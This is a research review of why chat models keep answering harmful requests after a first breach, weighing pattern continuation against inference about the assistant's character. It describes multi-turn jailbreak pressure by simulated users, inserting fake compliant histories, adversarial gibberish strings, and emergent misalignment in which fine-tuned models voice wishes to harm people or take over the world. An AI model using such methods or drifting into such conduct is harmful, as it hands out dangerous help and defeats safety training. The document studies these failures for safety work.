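# Pattern continuation versus self-concept as explanations of continued compliance after a first harmful answer

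## What has to be explained when a model keeps complying

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests, such as how to build a weapon or which prescription drug to take for a dangerous infection without seeing a doctor. Sometimes a model answers such a request anyway, and once it has done so in a conversation, it often does so again. In this report, a *breach* is the first answer that breaks a rule the model normally follows, and *post-breach compliance* is further rule-breaking answers in the same conversation. Researchers disagree about why compliance tends to continue after a breach, and some of the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks.

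### How a chat model comes to read its own answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of roughly 3.5 English characters each, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred steps. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Because of this chance, the model can refuse a request on one run and fully answer it on the next. The *risk* that a model complies at a given point is the share of runs in which it would do so.

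A model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with a label before each message giving its role. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. To get an answer, the program sends the conversation so far, followed by an assistant label with nothing after it, and the model continues from there. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2, gets the answer, and then asks for 9 / 2. The second time, the model receives the first question, the first answer, the second question and the assistant label. All the text the model reads before producing its next token is its *context*, which includes its own earlier answers.

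The gpt-oss models generate private reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers to delete that reasoning from earlier turns once the final answer is done, with an exception for tool use. In ordinary chat, then, a model that has given a harmful answer has that answer in its context but not the reasoning that led to it. Any effect of the breach on later turns must come from the text left in the conversation.

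Pretraining, the first stage of training, only teaches a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers teach refusal in further training, for instance by having people rank sample answers and shifting the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the models to refuse a wide range of content, to withstand attempts to get around the refusals, and to prioritise conflicting instructions by role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Because the assistant's own messages rank below the user's, an earlier harmful answer has little authority as an instruction to produce another.

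Continued compliance after a first harmful answer needs explaining because a model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout a conversation, and the request at the sixth turn may be no worse than the one the model refused at the first. The context has changed, however, and now contains a harmful answer under the assistant's label. According to *pattern continuation*, text in which harmful requests get answers makes more such text probable, without any inference about character. According to *character inference*, the model infers from the transcript what sort of speaker this assistant is and writes what that speaker would say next; an assistant that has just helped with a weapon would probably help again. In a stronger version, *self-attribution*, the model treats the earlier act as its own and draws conclusions specific to itself. That would bring it closer to what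 psychologists of addiction call the abstinence violation effect, the human tendency to relapse fully after taking one lapse as proof of personal failure.

### Refusals over fifty answers

Multi-turn tests of refusal commonly last only three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models of modest size from OpenAI, Meta and Google with two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a doctor and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

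Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting messages from both speakers after the opening request, so the assistant's sixth answer is at depth 11 and its fifty-first is at depth 101. For the short conversations, they built complete trees. The assistant gave two answers to the opening request, the simulated user gave two replies to each answer, and so on to depth 11, where each tree has 2¹¹ = 2,048 endpoints. They built ten trees for each model and request. Because the number of branches doubles with every message, they could not build complete trees to depth 101, so they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

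| Model | Request | Safe at first answer | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All six series fall, and all six are lower at depth 101 than at depth 11. The decline starts around depth 3 or 4 and is gentler afterwards. The starting figures are imprecise because each row has only twenty first answers, two from each of ten trees, so 85% means seventeen out of twenty. The later figures are based on thousands of answers, and the drop is far too large to be explained by the imprecision at the start. However, two requests are too few to show how common such a decline is. All the figures also depend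 on one classifier, whose output may change as the conversation around an answer grows more hostile.

The classifier also labelled the simulated user's messages, many of which were unsafe early on. The share of safe messages generally rose over the long conversations, and after depths 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the time, but the assistant's answers kept getting worse. If each answer had depended only on the message just before it, the milder messages should have brought back some of the refusals. Salmani and Lewis take the continued decline as a sign that history matters, because earlier demands, partial concessions and unsafe answers all stay in the context and can shape later answers.

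They interpret this evidence cautiously. A message can pass the classifier and still serve the harmful goal through indirect wording or a reference to an earlier turn, such as "And after that?", which is innocent on its own. The milder tone may also have been partly a result of the compliance, since a user who is already getting answers has less need to press. More generally, as Salmani and Lewis point out, the number of turns, the accumulated user messages and the assistant's earlier answers "all change together" in such a conversation, and their experiments do not separate them.

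### Why the first breach may not be the cause

The rates in the table are averages over all answers at a given depth, whether or not the assistant had already complied. They would fall in the same way if the user's accumulating pressure weakened the assistant's resistance equally in every conversation and the first harmful answer had no effect on later ones.

An obvious fix is to check whether conversations with an early breach go on to have more breaches than those without one. This comparison can also mislead. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, nothing the assistant does at one turn affects the next. Half carry a 10% risk of compliance at every turn, perhaps because the model was thoroughly trained to refuse the request. The other half carry a 60% risk, perhaps because the request is borderline. The average risk is 35%.

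At the first turn, the assistant complies in 50 of the low-risk conversations and 300 of the high-risk ones. Of those 350 conversations, it complies again at the second turn in 185 (5 low-risk and 180 high-risk), or 53%. Of the 650 that began with a refusal, it complies at the second turn in 165, or 25%. After two compliances in a row, the rate at the third turn is 59%. Each conversation's risk stays the same throughout. The rates differ because conversations in which the assistant has already complied are more likely to have been high-risk from the start, but the pattern could be mistaken for compliance making further compliance more likely.

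The result does not hang on the numbers chosen. If the risk *p* differs between conversations but stays fixed within each, the rate of compliance after one compliance is

mean(*p*) + variance(*p*) / mean(*p*),

here 0.35 + 0.0625/0.35 = 0.53. It exceeds the average whenever conversations differ in risk.

Economists know this problem from studying unemployment, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, named two possible explanations. In *true state dependence*, an otherwise identical person who had not gone through the event would behave differently afterwards. In *spurious* state dependence, past experience only reflects lasting differences between people that nobody measured. He pictured each person drawing balls from an urn, with a red ball meaning that the event happens. If the urns have different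 but fixed contents, the dependence is spurious, as in the example above. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls, the dependence is true. He also described urns whose contents change between draws regardless of what was drawn, much like a conversation that deteriorates under pressure whatever the assistant has answered. In his own data on married women's employment, earlier work did affect current work among women past their childbearing years, but methods that handled the differences between women badly would "dramatically overstate" the effect. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that even when data rule out fixed differences, this is not enough to distinguish state dependence from differences that shift over time.

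Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran 500 scripts on eight models. In each script, a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication guidance, and sends two follow-ups whose wording was fixed beforehand. The second answer was unsafe 88.8% of the time after an unsafe first answer and 53.7% of the time after a safe one. Some of that 35-point gap arises because the mix of models differs between the two groups. Llama 4 Maverick gave an unsafe first answer to 55.0% of the scripts, and Grok 4.3 to only 14.8%. Adjusting Jamil and Schmitt's counts so that both groups have the same mix raises the rate after a safe first answer to about 60% and shrinks the gap to about 29 points. The gap appears within every model, ranging from 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41 for Claude Opus 4.6.

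That leaves differences between the scripts. First answers were unsafe in 42.0% of conversations about urinary and kidney infections and in 9.2% of those about fever in infants. Among conversations with a safe first answer, 67.8% of the urinary ones still turned unsafe later, compared with 54.3% of the infant ones. A first-turn breach can't explain these cases, so some scripts seem riskier from the start. This could account for most of the remaining 29 points or rather little.

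*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for milder faults, such as flattery or claims to human feelings. When a model's first reply broke a rule, the model broke the same rule again within the next three exchanges in 82.4% of cases, compared with 45.9% after a clean first reply. After a first violation, the rate stayed nearly level over the next three turns, at 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5%. Fixed differences in risk predict a level rate, and so does a causal effect that acts once and lasts. An effect that grew with each new violation would have raised the rate. After a clean first reply, the rate rose from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth. A general drift with conversation length would produce that rise, but fixed risks alone would not.

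*Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark in which users clarify what they want after the first answer, reports that conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness whether that answer was a firm refusal or partial compliance.

Sorting finished conversations more finely will not settle the question, because they may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The conversation trees that Salmani and Lewis generated allow a better comparison. Two answers to the same context differ only through random sampling, so when one is safe and the other is not, the branches that follow could be compared. Salmani and Lewis report rates by depth and do not make this comparison. Even if they had, the later user messages would also differ between the branches, because their simulated user reacts to each answer.

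Researchers can test whether the breach itself matters by taking one conversation, inserting or removing the breach, keeping every user message and setting the same, and running the next turn many times. Heckman could not rerun a woman's working life without her first job, but the equivalent is easy with a language model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that programmers ordinarily send the whole history with each request and that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. The replacement for the breach has to be chosen carefully, because a refusal can also affect the next answer. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that models complied with ambiguous cybersecurity requests 81.0% of the time after an invented history of acceptance, 57.8% after one of refusal and 75.3% with no history. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), however,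 found in *History Anchors* that the strongest safety-trained models almost never carried on from three inserted harmful actions under a neutral instruction. A difference that survives such a swap is true state dependence in Heckman's sense. Pattern continuation and character inference both predict such a difference, so the swap can show that the breach matters but not which explanation is right.

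## How pattern continuation would produce the effect

Pattern continuation is the simpler explanation of how one harmful answer could make another more likely. It relies only on next-token prediction, and it works the same way whether the preceding text is harmful or harmless.

### One prediction at a time

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the tokens before it:

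P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule, and it also works sentence by sentence. For example, suppose a harmful answer has three sentences, with probabilities invented for illustration. The model is well trained to refuse, so the first compliant sentence has a probability of only 10%. Once that sentence is in the context, a refusal would be an odd continuation, so the second sentence has a probability of 90% and the third 95%. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 9%, and it is improbable almost entirely because of its first sentence. If every sentence were as improbable as the first, the probability would be 0.1%.

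At the next turn, the context contains the full harmful answer. Suppose this raises the probability of another compliant opening from 10% to 40%, while the probability of completing a harmful answer after such an opening stays at 85%. The probability of a second harmful answer then rises from 8.5% to 34%.

The chain rule holds for any way of assigning probabilities to text, so it doesn't favor either account. A model that inferred the speaker's character would also write one token at a time. Pattern continuation adds the claim that the probability rises from 10% to 40% because similar text has just occurred and text tends to continue as it began.

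Language models learn to continue repeated patterns. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of a small Llama model, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Sequences of random words also became far more probable after ten repeats, and it is hard to see what character a model could infer from those. Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again, so a model predicts such text more accurately if it assigns repeated words a higher probability.

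### How a model finds a pattern and continues it

Part of the mechanism is known. Language models contain *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies one kind, the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

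One example is a model continuing the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". When the model processes the first "sat", a head in an early layer adds to that position the information that the previous token was "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position carrying this information and raises the probability of its token, "sat", coming next. Once "sat" is part of the text, the same two steps make "on" more probable, and so on to the end of the sentence. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

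Literal copying can't explain much about harmful answers, because the second harmful request usually needs different words from the first. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar heads also match more loosely, finding earlier text that resembles the current text and making something like what followed it more likely. Their evidence that induction heads drive most learning from context is causal for small, simplified models, but only correlational for large ones.

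Later work has found that separate attention heads support looser kinds of continuation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. Disabling the exact-token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied heads that encode a task from a few examples, such as translating a word or giving its opposite. They gave 12 models ten worked examples and a new case, then disabled different heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did little task encoding hurt accuracy no more than removing heads at random. Removing the task-encoding heads hurt accuracy badly, and the gap widened with model size. *How Depth Growth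 and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same ordering in three newer models, although induction heads mattered more there for predicting later tokens in ordinary text.

Models also copy the format of earlier answers. Yan and colleagues gave a 65-billion-parameter Llama model sample multiple-choice questions before a real one. Rewording the "Answer:" label or the option letters greatly weakened the model's tendency to reply with a single letter, but blanking out the content of the sample questions and options did not.

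### What the account claims about a breach

In a conversation with one harmful answer, the user sends a second harmful request, phrased much like the first, and the program adds the assistant label. The model's attention heads match this label to the earlier one, which also followed a request of this kind. The features of the earlier answer, such as its affirmative opening, numbered list and matter-of-fact tone, become more probable. So does answering the request in full, which is the task the first exchange exemplifies. Once the model has generated an affirmative opening, the rest of the answer is likely to follow.

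On this account, continued compliance depends on how similar the new request is to the one the model answered and how recently it answered. The model represents features of the text, such as topic, format and task, but no trait of the speaker. It would continue good and bad text alike, so a refusal should make further refusals more likely. This fits the lower compliance that Yang, Hong and colleagues found after an invented history of refusal. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) similarly reports that in ordinary tasks, models stuck to their previous reply about equally strongly whether the conversation so far was of high or low quality.

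Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, observed the imitation inside models that act over many turns, for example to get through a maze. Each token in the current reply drew disproportionately on tokens at similar positions in previous replies, as if the model were following a template. As the conversation grew, the model's attention to its own earlier replies rose, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about level. Periodically deleting most of the history raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 54.4 to 68.9 across eight environments. Attention patterns only show where a model draws information from, so they are weaker evidence than disabling an attention head, but the pattern-continuation account does predict the gain from deletion.

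Simple measures of similarity and recency do not predict copying well, however. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested a rule that picked the earlier occurrence preceded by the longest matching run of words. The rule agreed with the model's copying heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads were right and the rule chose differently, and in those cases the heads usually copied from an occurrence that was not the most recent. More repetition does not always make a phrase more likely either. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured a repeated phrase's probability one clause after the block of repeats. In all 13 models, that probability first rose with the number of copies and then fell.

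*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against mere copying of words. Armstrong fixed a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" as either yes or no, so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and measured how this shifted the model's answer to a different question about chess. Across 22 open-weight models, the first answer shifted the second. For some pairs of questions, a first yes made a second yes less likely, which copying "yes" could not do. Similarity in the questions' wording did not account for the pattern. Most of the effect depended on a single direction in the model's activations (its internal numerical state), which was shared across topics. When Armstrong removed this direction, at most 17% of the effect remained.

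A defender of pattern continuation can accept all this and say that the relevant similarity is one of meaning, which models learn and no simple rule captures. That is reasonable, but it brings the account closer to the self-concept explanation. "This is a text in which harmful requests get answers" is an abstract description, and it is close to "this is an assistant that answers harmful requests." The two explanations stay distinct only if the defender denies that the model draws on any trait of the speaker. Such a trait could also affect the model's answers to quite different requests.

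### A running sum that goes wrong

The best evidence that a model's own faults can perpetuate themselves comes from work unrelated to harm, and an early hint came from programming. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on completing functions from public code and checked the results for simple faults. When the existing code used a name that it never defined, a model with two billion parameters made the same kind of mistake in 26% of its completions, about eight times as often as otherwise. For another fault, a text template with nothing to fill in, the ratio was over 200. The faults in the existing code were other people's, not the model's own. Ding and colleagues also did not edit the files to test whether those faults caused the model's mistakes. Some code may simply invite a certain mistake from whoever works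 on it, in which case the earlier fault need not have caused the later one.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed this difficulty by editing the history. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

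A run with one mistake counts as failed, so some decline was inevitable. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the earlier total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell too. Either the conversation was getting too long for the models, or the mistakes in it were causing more mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were the same length. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, which they call the *self-conditioning effect*. This is true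 state dependence, because the experimenters decided which histories contained errors.

Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but size did not prevent self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the injected errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of a useful ability. A model learns from examples in its context because it predicts the most likely continuation, and larger models do this better. If the context is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

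Self-conditioning also occurs outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failures from three tests of models acting as agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, with an early mistake leading to a run of others. This estimate is rough, and they note that the correctness of a single step is often debatable in such tasks.

Arithmetic has no moral content, so a model that adds badly after a history of bad addition cannot be acting on a judgement that it is immoral, or that it has already broken its rules and may as well go on. Faulty behaviour can therefore persist without moral self-judgement, and anyone who uses such a judgement to explain continued compliance after a harmful answer has to show that it adds to the explanation. Harmful compliance may still persist for a different reason. Developers train models to resist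 harmful requests but don't train them in the same way to resist wrong totals, and in the strongest models that Rodríguez Salgado tested, the training against harmful requests could outweigh the influence of the context.

### Does the model infer an incompetent speaker?

Character inference is also a plausible explanation of this result. The model may have read a long series of wrong totals, concluded that this assistant is bad at arithmetic, and written what such an assistant would write next. Incompetence is a trait, though not a moral one. Sinha and colleagues come close to this view when they compare their result with findings that larger models shift more in personality during long conversations, and say that here "the drift is toward a personality that makes errors".

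The reply is stronger because the correct total is different at almost every turn, so copying an earlier wrong number would not reproduce the pattern of errors. To keep giving wrong totals, the model has to be sensitive to the mismatch between the earlier totals and the list of values. Pattern continuation can explain this through task encoding, since each earlier turn is a worked example and the wrong ones exemplify a task in which totals change by arbitrary amounts. But a model would make the same predictions about the next sum whether it tracked the unreliability of the answers or of the answerer. Sinha and colleagues only measured more sums, so their experiment can't distinguish the two.

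The kind of error is more informative. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, repeatedly asked models the same multiple-choice question and inserted the same wrong answer, chosen at random, as the assistant's reply each time. In three small open-weight models, average accuracy fell by 10–42% after one such reply and by 24–62% after five. On hard science questions with four options, a model that had only inferred that the speaker was ignorant should spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options and choose the inserted one about a third of the time. Across seven models, 45–87% of the wrong answers matched the inserted one after two repeats, and 75–99% after ten. This repetition of a particular mistake favours continuation over general incompetence, but it is not decisive, because an assistant that stands by its answers would also repeat itself.

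*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem. Models were shown a wrong draft solution, asked to check it and then asked to solve the problem afresh. One task was to make 24 from four given numbers using ordinary arithmetic. The new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it. A general decline in mathematical ability would not explain why the models went wrong in the same way as the draft. The models told to reject the draft also had no answer of their own to defend, so a wish to defend one would not explain the resemblance either.

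### Models that reason before they answer

Sinha and colleagues found one group of models that did not self-condition, the Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode switched on, which write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues removed the reasoning from earlier turns but left the wrong answers in the context. They offer two explanations. First, thinking models receive further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the habit of continuing the text. Second, without the old reasoning, each turn's reasoning starts fresh, and in the samples they inspected, it did not refer back to earlier answers.

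Step-by-step reasoning alone does not prevent the effect. Sinha and colleagues also asked Gemma 3 models, which lack the thinking models' special training, to work step by step. When the researchers deleted the earlier working from the history, the models continued that format and stopped showing their working, despite an explicit instruction to show it. The researchers therefore kept the working in, and with artificial histories that included faulty working, accuracy still fell as errors increased. The thinking models differed from the Gemma models in family, training and what the history contained, so the experiment doesn't show which difference protected them.

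The protection also has limits. All eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested were reasoning models, and some belonged to the same Qwen3 family. On difficult science questions, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 58% to 34% and that of GPT-OSS-20B from 47% to 17%. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On one set of 21 competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro did not fall. A draft gives a model more to continue than the histories in the running-sum task did, because it contains a whole line of argument about the problem to be solved, while the histories contained only totals.

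Pattern continuation explains this contrast fairly well. Fresh reasoning puts a long stretch of new text between the old answers and the next one, so the most recent and most relevant text is no longer a list of mistakes. When the context contains a detailed wrong argument, the model can imitate it in its reasoning, and the effect returns. Character inference explains the running sum less well. The evidence of incompetence, up to 99 wrong answers in a row, was still in the context, and an incompetent speaker should reason incompetently too. Character inference could account for the result only if the thinking mode brings back the competent persona that training attached to it, whatever the transcript suggests. This is possible, but nothing in the experiment supports it.

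It is unclear how far this result applies to harmful requests. A model that reasons about a sum can get it right by consulting the list of values and ignoring its earlier answers. Deciding whether to help with a dangerous request takes judgement, and the model's reasoning may treat the earlier answer as a precedent. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, but this did not prevent its decline in the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated. Either its earlier answers or the user's pressure could have caused that decline.

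## How inference about character would produce the effect

Character inference also starts from next-token prediction, because knowing who is writing often helps predict what comes next in ordinary text. A reader who realizes that a letter's writer is a habitual liar can expect more lies later in the letter, even on new subjects. On this account, one harmful answer makes another more likely because it changes what the model infers about the assistant in the transcript.

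### Predicting text by working out who wrote it

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claimed that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough, partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claimed that this picture then affects what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and intentions affect what they write.

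Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements (type A), some believe another set (type B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that author believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, none labeled by author. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the model's own articles were consistent with a type-A author and 33% with type B. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

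In this toy world, a type of author is the same thing as a type of article, so the result can't show that the model represents a person rather than a kind of text. It does show that a model trained only on prediction will learn an unlabelled fact about the source when that fact helps it predict. Andreas also describes a less artificial case, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether film reviews were favourable with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers set its value by hand, the model wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

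Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which separates the model (the simulator) from the characters it produces (the simulacra). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied this distinction to chatbots and compared a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object, and each answer rules out some objects. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot may name a different one that fits just as well when that reply is regenerated.

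Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out. Because the initial description of the assistant is necessarily brief, the conversation can extend or overwrite it, and a user can lead the chatbot to play a role its designers never intended. A breach would then be a reply that rules out many well-behaved characters. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they warn that further training may blur the line between simulator and character. They also take no position on whether the model explicitly represents the characters.

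### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the idea to models that have had further training after pretraining. In the paper, a *persona* is a character that a model can represent and speak as. A model learns many personas in pretraining, because predicting text about people requires some representation of them. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The personas also include fictional characters and AI systems, real and imagined.

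Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, shapes one persona, the *Assistant*, which speaks in the assistant's turns. After pretraining alone, the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about which it is. If the developers reward a certain answer, the versions of the Assistant that would have given it become more likely and the others less likely. The model can also learn new skills during post-training, such as the format for using a tool, but it learns them as facts about what the Assistant can do. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides some outside support by reporting that emotional content was as easy to read from models' internal states before post-training as after it, so post-training had evidently not created that representation.

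Marks and colleagues predict what a model will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. The same question applies during a conversation, because post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the context narrows it further. In their account, a model tends to answer a harmful request after a context full of examples of an assistant answering other harmful requests because those examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

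A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a single breach could have a similar effect. Suppose the model gives 95% weight to a careful Assistant, which answers a harmful request 2% of the time, and 5% to a lax one, which answers 90% of the time. The risk at the first request is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 6.4%. If the model happens to answer, Bayes' rule gives the lax Assistant a new weight of

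0.05 × 0.90 / 0.064 = 70%,

and the risk at the next request is 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.90, or 64%. Had the model refused, the risk would have fallen to 2.5%.

The arithmetic is the same as in the example of 1,000 conversations with fixed risks. But here the model itself infers a high risk from the breach and acts on that inference, so the breach actually raises the risk of another.

The size of the effect depends on how much weight the lax Assistant still has after training. If that weight is 0.1% instead of 5%, one breach raises the risk only from 2.1% to 5.8%. But three breaches in a row would raise it to 89%, which is hard to reconcile with Rodríguez Salgado's finding that the strongest safety-trained models almost never continued after three inserted harmful actions. For the risk to stay below 10% after three breaches, the lax Assistant would have to start with a weight of about one in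 a million. If it started with more, either these models did not treat the inserted actions as evidence about the Assistant, or something other than character kept them from continuing.

Marks and colleagues come closest to addressing continued compliance when they discuss meaningless strings of characters found by automated search. Adding one of these strings to a harmful request makes the model begin its answer compliantly. It is implausible that the model expects the Assistant to be more willing to help someone who types gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that the string exploits a fault in the model and that character inference takes over afterwards. Once the answer has begun compliantly, the model "will impute that the Assistant is most likely complying" and continue complying.

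Inferring that the Assistant is complying predicts only that it will keep complying for the rest of that answer, since complying is an action rather than a lasting trait. Pattern continuation predicts the same thing without referring to an Assistant. The two accounts make different predictions only if the model also infers something lasting about the Assistant's character.

Some of what chatbots write seems to come from no character at all. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself and apologised. People rarely reverse themselves like this over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model believes both that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it says no to such questions (perhaps because they look like trick questions), and fails to combine these conflicting beliefs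 into a believable person. They may be right, but if any incoherent output can be explained as a poor performance of the character, the theory needs an independent way to tell a poor performance from no performance at all.

### The same act in an innocent context

The main evidence for persona selection comes from training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws that the user had not requested. When they asked it about unrelated matters, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow examples to unrelated questions is called *emergent misalignment*. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that Owain Evans, who supervised the work, surveyed AI safety researchers shortly before publication, and few if any predicted the result. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*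 (2026) recounts that other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

Marks and colleagues explain the result by considering what kind of character would write such code. A programmer who slips flaws into other people's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on the code makes the model more likely to play characters like these, who would also give hostile answers to other questions. The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

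A critic can object that persona selection could also have explained a model that stayed well behaved, since most insecure code is written by careless programmers who mean no harm. But the explanation only requires that bad code make malice more likely than it was before, and malice may still be an unlikely explanation of the code. Emergent misalignment is likewise an increase from a very low level, since most of the trained model's answers remain harmless. The opposite result would also have been much harder to explain in the case of the bird names. Still, Marks and colleagues proposed the theory after these results were known, and a successful prediction would be stronger evidence for it.

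Stronger evidence comes from varying the context of the bad act. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was still insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad character. In the calculation above, the careful Assistant would then be as likely as the lax one to give the answer, so their weights would stay at 95% and 5%.

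Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They first trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish, in capital letters. A model trained this way normally uses both Spanish and capitals in other conversations too. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model wrote in English when the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

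The researchers then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When the instruction was removed after training, the models misbehaved far less outside the training task than models trained on the unmodified data, although they kept the narrow habit they had been trained in. For insecure code, an instruction that described the subtle errors also worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not. So the effect depends on the meaning of the instruction.

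Tan and colleagues propose that a model normally infers malign intent from the training examples and moves away from the Assistant's usual character, and that the instruction explains the intent away. The educational request does this by making the code innocent. An instruction that calls the assistant evil doesn't make the code innocent, but it already accounts for an evil act, so the act gives the model no new evidence about the Assistant's character when the instruction is absent.

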